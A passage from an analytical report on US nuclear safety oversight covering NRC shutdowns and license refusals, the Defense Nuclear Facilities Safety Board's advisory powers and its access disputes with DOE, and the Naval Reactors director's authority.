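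The commission acted just as quickly eight years later at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. On March 24, 1987, its regional office heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room. On March 31 the NRC ordered the running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to its *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). The other reactor was already off for refueling. The agency's executive director issued the order, so the commissioners did not have to vote first. No equipment had failed. The NRC's legal ground was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and it repeated this in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

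Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years. In April 1989 the commissioners voted three to zero to let it restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had fined individual operators.

But the NRC had been slow to notice the trouble. It had inspectors at the site but learned about the sleeping from a worker's anonymous tip. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, it had also issued eight notices of violation against the plant since 1970 and collected $485,000 in fines. In the shutdown order, the NRC acknowledged a continuing pattern of bad management. GAO also found that the NRC had no criteria for what should happen after a shutdown, so it had to work out with the company what would be good enough for a restart.

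Guards at the same plant were later caught sleeping. In 2008 the NRC gave the owner a "White" finding, a fairly mild grade, but did not fine it or shut the plant down. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists considered this response absurdly light, though it noted that managers in the 1980s had known about the control room sleeping and tolerated it.

### Davis-Besse and the order the NRC did not issue

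In 2001, inspections at other plants found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refueling shutdown the following spring.

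In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. FirstEnergy then offered to bring its refueling forward to mid-February, and the NRC accepted and didn't issue the order. The plant ran about six weeks past the original deadline. In March 2002, while repairing a nozzle, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, not designed to carry that load, was holding back the reactor's pressure.

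That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the agency had informally begun to require near-absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this. The staff had judged that six more weeks of operation would add little risk, and nobody there had expected corrosion on this scale. FirstEnergy had also misled them. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information.

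Meserve's defense has some force, because the NRC was deciding about cracks and did not know about the hole. But in 1979 it had closed five plants because their owners could not show that the pipes were safe, and its legal powers were no weaker in 2001. FirstEnergy could not show that its nozzles were sound without shutting the plant to inspect them, and this time the NRC let it wait. The case suggests that separating the regulator from the promoter is not enough, because the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power in 2001 and its managers still seem to have given a lot of weight to the company's costs.

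### Oklo and refusal by license

A reactor is much easier to refuse before it is built. In March 2020 the company Oklo applied to build Aurora, a small fast reactor producing about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The application was the first for a combined license for an advanced fission design that the NRC had accepted for review. On January 6, 2022, after almost 22 months of questions, audits and meetings, the NRC (2022) denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information on several key topics.

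The NRC denied Oklo's application without finding the reactor unsafe. According to its letter to the company, the gaps in information were so large that the staff could not even draw up a schedule for the review. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* (2022) reported that Oklo was free to apply again or ask for a hearing. The NRC did not have to identify a hazard, because Oklo had to show that the reactor was safe and had not done so. At Davis-Besse the staff had also lacked information, but that reactor was already running, and the lack of information ended up favoring the company.

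### Too close to the industry

After a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half the core to melt at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and of keeping "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". This is plausible, since the act had transferred nearly all of the NRC's staff from the AEC four years earlier.

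Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss. Carter kept the five commissioners, but his 1980 reorganization plan, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gave the chairman more control over the staff so that the public could hold one person accountable. The plan left policy and individual cases to the full commission.

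The NRC's conduct in the following years is the best evidence against the charge that the industry had captured it. It issued no new operating licenses until February 1980, rewrote its rules on training and emergencies, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The companies did not feel that they controlled it. In a 1994 consultants' study that several utilities paid for, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not do what it asked. The study also found that inspectors often demanded things the rules did not require.

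Yet in 1997 GAO faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants and not making their owners correct known safety problems. Longstreth and colleagues write that Congress saw the NRC as both "captured and capricious". An agency can be both if its inspectors quarrel with a company over paperwork while their superiors hesitate to order an expensive shutdown.

The industry also had influence through Congress. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it moved to rules based on measured risk. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, said the agency was already working on them. The NRC then suspended its oversight program and, after consulting the industry, introduced a new one in 2000, which ranks problems by their importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new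 system, so the threat may well have improved regulation. It also showed how quickly someone with power over the NRC's budget could make it change course.

### Too ready to refuse

The other standing criticism is that a body charged only with safety will refuse too much. Congress will blame its officials by name if they approve a reactor that later melts down, but if they delay a good reactor for five years, hardly anyone will notice the lost electricity or the coal burned instead. Each extra question looks prudent to the official who asks it, and the applicant pays to answer it. Rules written for older designs make the problem worse. Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force told a Senate subcommittee in 2016 that applying the NRC's rules to advanced reactors was like judging electric cars by their catalytic converters.

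In 2016 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse shared Commissioner Libby's old fear of stifling the industry, worrying about new reactors being "smothered in the crib". By 2024 large majorities in both parties had accepted this argument. That year's ADVANCE Act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and made it easier for the agency to hire. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include the aim of not unnecessarily limiting the safe use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology.

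The construction record gives the criticism some support. Beaver Valley 1 got its operating license six years after its construction permit. Beaver Valley 2, begun a few years later at the same site, took thirteen years, and requirements changed repeatedly while it was being built. But construction costs began to rise sharply in the 1970s, and utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island.

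The NRC's defenders can also point to the reactors planned in the 2000s, because the market stopped far more of them than the agency did. The NRC hired about a third more staff for an expected revival of nuclear power, and by 2010 utilities had submitted 18 applications for 28 reactors. Then a recession held down demand for electricity, and cheap shale gas undercut nuclear power. Construction began on four of the reactors, and only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have gone into service.

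This evidence cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out companies that never applied. A developer with a novel design and little money may give up after estimating the cost of a review, and the record will show no refusal. Oklo may have prepared its application poorly, or the NRC may have been too demanding when it spent nearly two years asking questions about a very small reactor. The critics are probably right about the costs for small developers with unusual designs, but they are less convincing when they blame the NRC for the long pause in building large plants.

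The ADVANCE Act took away none of the NRC's powers, including its power to refuse a license or shut a plant, but the commission's staff now have to consider the harm of refusing needlessly. This duty is much weaker than the AEC's instruction to create an industry. Executive orders since May 2025 have pressed the commission much harder than the Act did. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, worry that too much change could take away the public confidence that an independent regulator gives nuclear power.

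### The weapons plants stay outside

The NRC's powers described so far apply to civilian licensees, but the 1974 act also subjected a few government facilities to licensing, mainly demonstration reactors and storage sites for high-level waste. The Senate committee chose reactors for their eventual commercial purpose rather than their danger, because it wanted the NRC's staff to learn about new technology early and license the later commercial plants faster.

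The committee expected the weapons program to change very little. It wrote that ERDA would carry out its defense work under the same security "and in much the same manner" as the AEC. Military development and production was the largest item in ERDA's planned budget, at about $1.5 billion, slightly ahead of the civilian energy programs that came from the AEC. The committee asked whether the military work should move to the Defense Department, and the bill ordered a one-year study of that, but the committee did not propose that the NRC license the work.

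The act also provided that nothing in the section setting up the NRC's reactor office would limit "in any way" ERDA's responsibility for the safe operation of its own facilities. Congress had decided that the promoter of civilian nuclear power should not judge its safety. ERDA took over the government's plutonium factories at Hanford, Savannah River and Rocky Flats from the AEC in January 1975, however, and it alone decided whether they were safe enough to run.

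## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the limits of advice

Like ERDA before it, DOE judged the safety of its own weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the DNFSB to monitor them from outside. The board has a legal right to enter almost any part of the plants and read almost any document, but it cannot order anyone to stop work.

### Why Congress acted, and why it chose advice

The plants' problems were coming to light before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. In December 1984 a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, shut down after DOE disclosed that the plant's ventilation system had released too much uranium dust. Senator John Glenn of Ohio began hearings the next year. The hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked from Fernald into the nearby river valley over three decades, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a history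 the Library of Congress prepared for the board (Offenhauer 2009). Nobody could document what had happened to another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride.

Between 1979 and 1987, GAO wrote 21 reports on safety, health and pollution in the weapons program and kept asking for more independent oversight. It reasoned that as long as the safety reviewers were part of DOE, the department would trade off safety against production whenever it drew up a budget.

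Chernobyl made these findings much harder to ignore. Hanford's plutonium-producing N Reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, as Chernobyl did. DOE shut it for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. One congressman quoted a constituent who compared DOE's self-regulation to "Dracula guarding the blood bank". The Cold War was also easing, which weakened the argument for letting the plants regulate themselves in secret.

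Members of Congress agreed much more readily on the need for an outside body than on its powers. One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. Another, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington State, would have created an agency under a single administrator, who could suspend work at a plant that did not reasonably protect the public. Glenn proposed a board of three nuclear safety experts. The sponsors wanted a body with "real teeth", and several of them said DOE would ignore a purely advisory one.

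The NRC did not want the job because it had no experience of weapons production, had limited resources, and valued the separation between military and civilian uses of atomic energy. Defense officials and their allies in Congress feared that a strong regulator would cause enough delay and expense to amount to "unilateral disarmament". The Senate Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn, wanted the energy secretary to have the final say. It also thought the plants were safer than their critics did, and quoted a National Academy of Sciences study that found no major accidents at DOE's production reactors.

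The House and Senate compromised on a five-member board that could investigate and make recommendations. The law, enacted on September 29, 1988, left the decisions with the secretary of energy. The first members took office in 1989.

### The case for advice

The board later made the fullest case for this arrangement. In the mid-1990s, DOE's leaders proposed having an outside regulator oversee the department's nuclear safety. Congress asked the board for its opinion, and the board replied that Congress had been right to choose the arrangement in 1988 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 1998).

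The board's first argument was that if an outside agency regulated the weapons plants, DOE would start to treat safety as a separate goal for someone else to weigh, and every conflict between safety and the weapons mission would need a third party to settle it. With an adviser, the energy secretary remains responsible for both the warheads and the people who make them. The secretary cannot blame a regulator for a late warhead or excuse an accident by saying that a regulator had approved the work.

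The board also feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use the hearings, appeals and lawsuits that come with licensing to obstruct production. It cited a planned uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose application had failed after several years of hearings. Refusing a license to a weapons plant would stop work that the President and Congress had ordered, and a fine would take money away from safety.

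Supporters of the advisory model expect publicity to give the advice force. The board publishes its recommendations, and the secretary must answer each one publicly. A secretary who rejects the advice of five recognized experts takes a considerable risk, because the reasons for rejecting it will be on record if the accident they warned of happens. The arrangement is also cheap. The board had spent less than $15 million a year on average, while the NRC estimated that regulating DOE would cost it $150 million to $200 million a year. That comparison overstates the difference in cost, since the NRC's estimate covered all of DOE's nuclear facilities and the board oversees only the defense ones.

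The board had an interest in this debate, because the plan that DOE's leaders preferred would have abolished it after ten years. Its evidence on safety was also weaker than its evidence on cost. It credited its own pressure with improving DOE's safety management, but conceded that "any external regulator could reasonably have been expected to have an equivalent effect". Its warnings about delay were mostly predictions, since no outside agency had ever licensed the nuclear safety of an American weapons plant. Delay is still a reasonable worry, because a hearing that holds up a warhead at a bad moment could weaken the country's nuclear deterrent, which is more serious than the money a power station's owner loses to a delay.

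### What the board can do

The President appoints the five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party and none with significant financial ties to DOE or its contractors. Three members make a quorum. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff to watch roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. It keeps resident inspectors at five of those sites.

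The Board's statute, reprinted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2020), gives it some powers that most advisers lack. It can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and require reports from the secretary of energy. Its jurisdiction does not cover the safety of the weapons themselves or Naval Reactors. It must review the design of every new defense nuclear facility before construction begins, but neither its action nor its failure to act may "delay or prevent" the construction. By contrast, a company that needs a license for its reactor, as Oklo did, cannot build it until the NRC agrees.

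### A recommendation's path, in days

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it set out the process for the board's formal recommendations. The board first gives the secretary 30 days to comment on a draft, a step Congress added in 2013. It then sends the secretary the final version and promptly publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the public has 30 days to comment. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more.

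If the secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board must either reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which can be a second rejection, and must publish the reasons and send them to committees in both houses of Congress.

If the secretary accepts, DOE must send the board an implementation plan within 90 days of publishing the final decision. The secretary can take another 45 days by explaining the delay to the board and to Congress. DOE then has a year to carry out the plan, but if the work takes longer, the secretary only has to report why and when it will finish.

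| Step | Ordinary limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary comments on the draft | 30 days | 30 days, or more if the board agrees |
| Secretary accepts or rejects | 45 days | 90 days |
| Secretary makes a final decision after a rejection | 30 days | 30 days |
| Secretary sends an implementation plan | 90 days | 135 days |
| *Total before there is a plan* | *195 days* | *285 days* |
| DOE carries out the plan | 365 days | No fixed limit |

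The longest path therefore takes 285 days to produce a plan and 650 days, or about 21 months, to reach the date by which DOE should have carried it out. The plant can keep running throughout this process, which would actually take longer because the law sets no time limit for the board to reaffirm its advice or for either side to publish its documents.

Even after accepting a recommendation, the secretary can decline to carry it out by determining that doing so is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would affect DOE's ability to meet the year's requirements for the nuclear stockpile. The secretary must report either determination to the President and Congress but does not need their approval.

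When a threat to public health and safety is imminent or severe, the board skips these steps and sends its recommendation to the President as well as to the secretary. The secretary gives the President a separate opinion, and the President decides. The board must promptly publish its recommendation, and the President must promptly tell Congress the decision and the reasons. This route is probably faster, but the law sets no deadline for the secretary or the President and does not let the board suspend the work while they decide.

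The law also exempts classified information from the duty to publish, so the board may have to raise a danger in private if describing it would reveal secrets.

### Accepted, rejected and unfinished

For a long time the arrangement seemed to work. By November 1998 the board had issued 38 sets of recommendations with 174 items, and no energy secretary had rejected a set. Offenhauer found that secretaries had still rejected none in 2009, and that DOE had written a plan for every set.

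Some of the board's earliest recommendations concerned plants that DOE had shut and wanted to restart, including the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina and the plutonium buildings at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The board pressed DOE to check before each restart that the equipment worked and the operators knew their procedures. DOE later made these readiness reviews a general requirement for starting or restarting its nuclear facilities.

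Congress briefly gave the board more than an advisory role at one Rocky Flats building, where its approval worked much like a license. In 1991 Congress barred DOE from resuming plutonium work in the building until the board found that DOE's response to its recommendations adequately protected the public. The board's *Board Enabling Legislation* lists this provision as related legislation.

Other recommendations changed how the whole department worked. The board says one from 1990 led DOE to bring its safety standards closer to the NRC's. Another, from 1993, led to DOE's first department-wide program for checking the technical qualifications of its safety staff.

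But a perfect acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence. Secretaries may have found the advice persuasive or feared the embarrassment of refusing it, or the board may have avoided recommending anything a secretary would refuse. The draft stage probably makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, since DOE can now object before the public sees the recommendation.

DOE's record of accepting the board's recommendations ended when it rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which the board issued in 2019 on the safety of the tritium facilities at Savannah River. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of warheads, and it decays fast enough that DOE must keep replacing it. The board was concerned that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to large doses of radiation.

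The board could still demand reports. In October 2023 it asked DOE for an annual report and briefing on improvements at the tritium facilities. DOE missed the one due on April 4, 2026.

DOE has not always carried out the recommendations it accepted, either. Recommendation 2020-1 asked DOE to strengthen its nuclear safety requirements, and the most important item in DOE's plan was a new nuclear safety order, due in December 2024. In May 2025 DOE told the board that it could not estimate when it would finish this order or two related standards. Lee (2026), by then the board's only remaining member, told Congress in January that DOE had still not delivered them.

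### The first fight over access

DOE challenged the board's access in 2018 with an internal directive, Order 140.1. The order treated DOE, rather than the board, as the judge of what the board needed to see, and it let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress responded in December 2019 by amending the law to require DOE to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considered necessary, instead of the earlier "ready access". The secretary could deny information only to a person who lacked the right security clearance or did not need it for their duties, and could not refuse access because DOE had put a facility in a low hazard category. Congress also required the board and the secretary to report twice a year on every written request that the secretary had denied.

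GAO concluded in 2020 that DOE had wrongly used the order to claim the right to decide on the board's access. DOE revised the order. In 2022, at Congress's direction, DOE and the board signed a memorandum of understanding and a supplementary agreement on how the board would get information.

The episode supports the case for advice to some extent, because DOE overreached and Congress corrected it within two years. But the new law gave the board no stronger remedy than a report to Congress. The board could already issue subpoenas, but to enforce one against DOE, it would have to ask a federal court to rule against another executive branch agency.

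### How the board lost its members

The board had problems of its own in 2018. Two outside reviews found that its members were badly divided and that their quarrels had damaged staff morale and the board's work. One review recommended bringing in new members. Congress agreed, and the same 2019 law barred members from staying on after their terms ended unless they were needed for a quorum.

This removed the quarreling members and made it much easier for the board to run out of members. The President must nominate each member and the Senate must confirm them, and the two members in office in 2025 told GAO that they had each waited more than a year. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty. One of the two was sworn in nearly two years into a term and was not eligible for another.

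The board last had all five members in 2017. It lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023, regained it in July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025, when the chair's term ended and left two members. The exception in the 2019 law could not keep Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, in office after his term ended on October 18, 2025, because there was no longer a quorum to preserve. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that his departure left Patricia Lee as the only member.

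If the President does not nominate a replacement within 180 days of a member's term ending, the law requires a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee that gives the reasons and a plan, and further reports if there is still no nominee. It does not require the President to fill the seat.

Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, so DOE has no new ones to answer. Board officials told GAO that after a year without a quorum, the board could offer DOE essentially nonbinding advice. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to the staff, including issuing reporting requirements. The inspectors also kept working and publishing their observations.

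In 2025, DOE officials told GAO that the board's vacancies did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. By April 2026, some DOE officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer requests, according to a letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The board replied that the duty to cooperate did not depend on how many members it had. The board appears to be right, since the law places no such condition on the duty to give it access.

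### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

The access dispute had begun again in 2025, over plans for fire protection. The NNSA was designing an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which test how plutonium behaves without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It was considering an exemption from DOE's rules on escape routes and automatic fire suppression, although its own experts had found that one was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried and failed for five months to discuss the fire plan with the NNSA. In the meantime, the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption.

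On March 10, 2026, senior officials of the NNSA and of DOE's cleanup office sent their field managers a memorandum on how to deal with the board. If managers thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to refer it to headquarters and DOE's lawyers instead of answering immediately.

DOE's officials gave several reasons. Field offices had complained that the board's staff were asking for more than the law allowed. The board's jurisdiction covers defense nuclear facilities, and many buildings on the same sites are neither nuclear nor used for defense. The officials also argued that the board may review only safety standards already in force, so DOE should not share drafts. DOE was also protecting the confidentiality of the President's and the secretary's deliberations. The memorandum described the board as an advisory agency, "not a regulatory body with enforcement powers".

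That last point is correct, and the board's jurisdiction is limited. But the board has the better argument about who decides what access it needs, because the law requires access to what "the Board considers necessary". Congress rejected DOE's position on drafts in 2019, when it forbade the board to publish "deliberative process information" that DOE had given it, a ban that would make little sense if DOE could withhold all such information. The ban also addresses much of the concern about candor, which the AEC had raised in 1956 about letters from the ACRS, because officials can share a draft without having it published.

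DOE also relied on the law that bars the board from involvement in the safety of atomic weapons. The board pointed out that the next sentence of that law gives it access to any weapons information it needs for its other duties.

In its July 10, 2026 report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. It listed eight explicit denials of access in six months, all by the NNSA.

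| What the board asked for | The NNSA's response or reason |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call between the NNSA and its sites | The call was only for the NNSA and its contractors |
| Managers' reports and startup notices from the Nevada site | It supplied them with material on other facilities blacked out |
| The Nevada site's schedule of safety analyses | It supplied the schedule with similar redactions |
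| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee | The reports contained deliberative information |
| To observe meetings on plans for buildings and equipment | The meetings were pre-decisional and mostly covered other facilities |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | The reviews were for internal purposes only |
| To observe meetings planning subcritical experiments | An internal review had decided not to invite the board |
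| Schedules for those experiments | They went beyond the board's mission |

The refusal over the planning meeting is easier to defend, because a meeting about many kinds of building may well include matters outside the board's jurisdiction. The refusal over Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, is much harder to justify. The NNSA had permanently exempted part of the plant and a planned storage project from rules on analyzing and controlling hazards. The board wanted to know whether the technical case for the exemptions was sound, which is the sort of question Congress created it to ask.

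The board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives. Stray electricity from a faulty tester could be very dangerous. In January and February 2026 the NNSA let the board's staff meet experts at Pantex and at Sandia National Laboratories. On March 11, the day after the memorandum's date, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. By July the NNSA had not announced a conclusion, and the board told Congress that it could not do the review.

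The board counted many other requests as denied in practice because DOE had not answered them for months. These included requests for drafts of new radiation rules and for an internal DOE study of the production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. DOE is supposed to be making 30 pits a year by 2030. The board had written to Wright about these problems in April and asked for a reply by May 30, but received none. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026) reported that DOE did not immediately respond to its request for comment on the July letter.

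The same letter recorded that DOE and its contractors had cooperated fully for most of the previous three decades. The 1998 defense of advice was therefore realistic about how the arrangement worked at the time. But it relied on secretaries who wanted the board's help, or at least wanted to avoid a public fight with it. A secretary under pressure to produce more warheads may be willing to have that fight.

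### Publicity without a quorum

DOE is rewriting many of its safety rules as it increases production. In August 2025 the NNSA's acting head set up a team to improve pit production and told it, among other things, to reduce some requirements for safety analysis. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the page for a November briefing, says the purpose of Project Velocity, a wider DOE and NNSA effort, "appears to be to weaken safety regulations and oversight" of weapons production. The association campaigns for arms control and is inferring the motive. Some old rules may well deserve to go, but outsiders now have less chance to find out which, because DOE has stopped using the system through which the board and DOE's own safety experts commented on proposed changes.

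The board can still publicize hazards it learns about. In the summer of 2026 it warned Congress about a June fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the board counted it as the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023, and that most of the plant's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression the rules require. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) covers a staff report on two narrowly avoided accidents at DOE's underground waste repository, also in New Mexico.

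These warnings show that a board with one member can still give the public useful information. But four similar fires in about three years suggest that public warnings have not been enough to make DOE fix the problem. In November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the board. Lee's term probably ends in 2027, and if nobody else has joined by then, the board will have no members.

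## Naval Reactors, where the builder enforces safety

The DNFSB has no jurisdiction over facilities and activities under Executive Order 12344, which governs Naval Reactors. This office, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, designs the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains the crews, and writes and enforces the safety rules. DOE had similar freedom to regulate itself at its weapons plants before 1988, with poor results. Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025).

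### Rickover's case for one responsible person

Hyman Rickover, the naval engineer who founded the program in 1948 and ran it until 1982, explained his approach to a House subcommittee in May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. He was then responsible for 153 reactors. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) complained that government usually puts different officials in charge of research, construction, training, and repair, and said that sharing responsibility "really means that no one is responsible".

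Rickover had therefore insisted that one person, an engineer, be responsible for both the Navy's and the AEC's parts of the job, from research through construction and training to repair. He mocked the idea that a management degree qualifies someone to run any program, because a manager who does not understand the details cannot tell when a subordinate is just hoping that things will work out. The person in charge has to resist the same hope. Rickover said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay.

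Rickover had also often come under pressure to reduce radiation shielding so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He refused, because taking 100 tons of shielding out of a typical submarine would have made it only 2 percent lighter while increasing the crew's radiation exposure tenfold. As a regulator inside the program, he knew both the weight and the dose, and could see at once that the trade was a bad one. An outside regulator would have had to get those numbers from the designers who wanted the lighter ship.

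If the one responsible person makes a mistake, nobody else in the program has the authority to correct it. Rickover relied on frequent audits, independent inspections during manufacture and reviews by outside experts to catch errors, but he decided what to do about the findings.

### Executive Order 12344

Rickover's authority depended heavily on support from Congress and from the AEC and its successor agencies. He told the subcommittee that the Navy and the Defense Department had not supported him as consistently. On February 1, 1982, the day Rickover retired, an order by President Ronald Reagan took effect to preserve the arrangement for Rickover's successors (Reagan Library 1982).

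Sections 1 and 2 set up a single program, split between DOE and the Navy, under one director. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but does not have to be a naval officer.

Under Section 3, the energy secretary and the Navy secretary appoint the director for an eight-year term, with the President's approval. The secretaries can end or extend the term if they both agree. They do not have to give a reason, so the director lacks for-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. Neither secretary can dismiss the director alone, but both work for the same President.

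Section 4 provides that a naval officer who becomes director is nominated for the rank of full admiral, which few officers outrank.

The director's duties in DOE and the Navy, listed in Sections 5 and 7, include design, construction, certification, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and disposal. Both sections also give the director "assistance and concurrence" in selecting, training, qualifying and assigning the people who operate the reactors. The director can therefore object to the choice of a particular officer as well as to a piece of equipment.

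Section 5 (for DOE) and Section 8 (for the Navy) make the director, whose program builds the reactors, also responsible for regulating their safety. That includes "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" to protect workers, crews, the public and the environment.

Under sections 6 and 9, the director answers to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer. In DOE, the director originally answered to the energy secretary through an assistant secretary. The director can also go directly to the Navy secretary or the energy secretary, which makes it harder for an official in between to suppress a warning.

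A president can normally revoke an earlier president's executive order with a signature. Congress prevented that for this order in October 1984 by enacting that its provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law", according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. When Congress created the NNSA in 1999, it made the Naval Reactors director one of the agency's deputy administrators. Under the section reprinted in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, the director reports to the energy secretary through the NNSA's head but keeps direct access to the secretary. In December 2025 Congress moved the 1984 sentence to the part of the Code that deals with the armed forces without changing its wording, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

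These laws protect the office better than the director who holds it. Rickover left because the Reagan administration chose not to extend his appointment. Of the six directors who have left since then, four stayed about eight years. John Richardson left after less than three, in 2015, to become Chief of Naval Operations. An ambitious director may therefore hope for promotion by the Navy leaders whose ships he regulates.

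### How the director can stop a ship

Several of the order's clauses together give the director the power to shut down a ship's reactor, though the order does not state this explicitly. The director is responsible for testing and certifying the reactor plant of a new ship, and can keep the ship in port by withholding approval, much as the NRC can keep a reactor from operating by withholding a license. Directors take part in the testing themselves. William Houston, the current director, told a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that he had led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025.

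Once a ship is in service, the director controls how the crew runs the reactor and helps decide who serves on the crew. Headquarters makes all major technical decisions about operations, so it can limit a reactor's power or forbid a procedure by changing the instructions. Every nuclear-trained officer must pass a headquarters examination to qualify as an engineer, and nobody can take command of a nuclear-powered ship without completing the course headquarters runs for captains. If the director withdraws approval of an engineer or a captain, the Navy has to find a replacement before it can properly operate the reactor.

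The director also has much better information than the DNFSB. Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at the shipyards, laboratories and main contractors, and they report to headquarters.

However, warships take their sailing orders from fleet commanders, not from the director. The Chief of Naval Operations is the director's superior in the Navy, and the order does not make the director's safety decisions final. An admiral who told a captain to ignore a reactor limit would undermine an arrangement that Congress has put into law, and the director could complain directly to both secretaries. But if the secretaries sided with the admiral, they could end the director's term and, with the President's approval, appoint someone more compliant. The President could also intervene as commander in chief.

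The order does not require any of these people to publish their reasons or tell Congress, so they could overrule the director quickly and in secret. The main obstacles are practical, since few people have the experience the order requires of a replacement, and a dismissed director could probably find sympathy in Congress. The director therefore has something close to a veto over contractors, shipyards and captains, but can resist the secretaries and the President mainly through persuasion and the threat of a damaging quarrel.

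### Reviewers without a vote

In 1979 Rickover told Congress that the NRC and the ACRS independently reviewed the safety of nuclear-powered ships, in addition to his own office. The NRC and ACRS reviews are advisory, because the Navy's reactors need no license. The reviewers may well have considerable influence, since a director who ignored them would look reckless if an accident followed. But the designs are secret, so outsiders can hardly judge how often the director has taken the reviewers' advice.

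The DNFSB has even less of a role. In a September 2003 letter, it thanked the director for sending the program's annual reports, which it thought showed a "continuing high degree of commitment" to protection (DNFSB 2003). The letter was a courtesy between agencies, and the board had no inspectors at the program's sites to check whether the reports were right.

Outsiders have more power over the program's waste and pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state officials inspect its laboratories under ordinary environmental laws, and Idaho has a court order on naval spent fuel. None of them has authority to stop a reactor at sea.

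### The safety record

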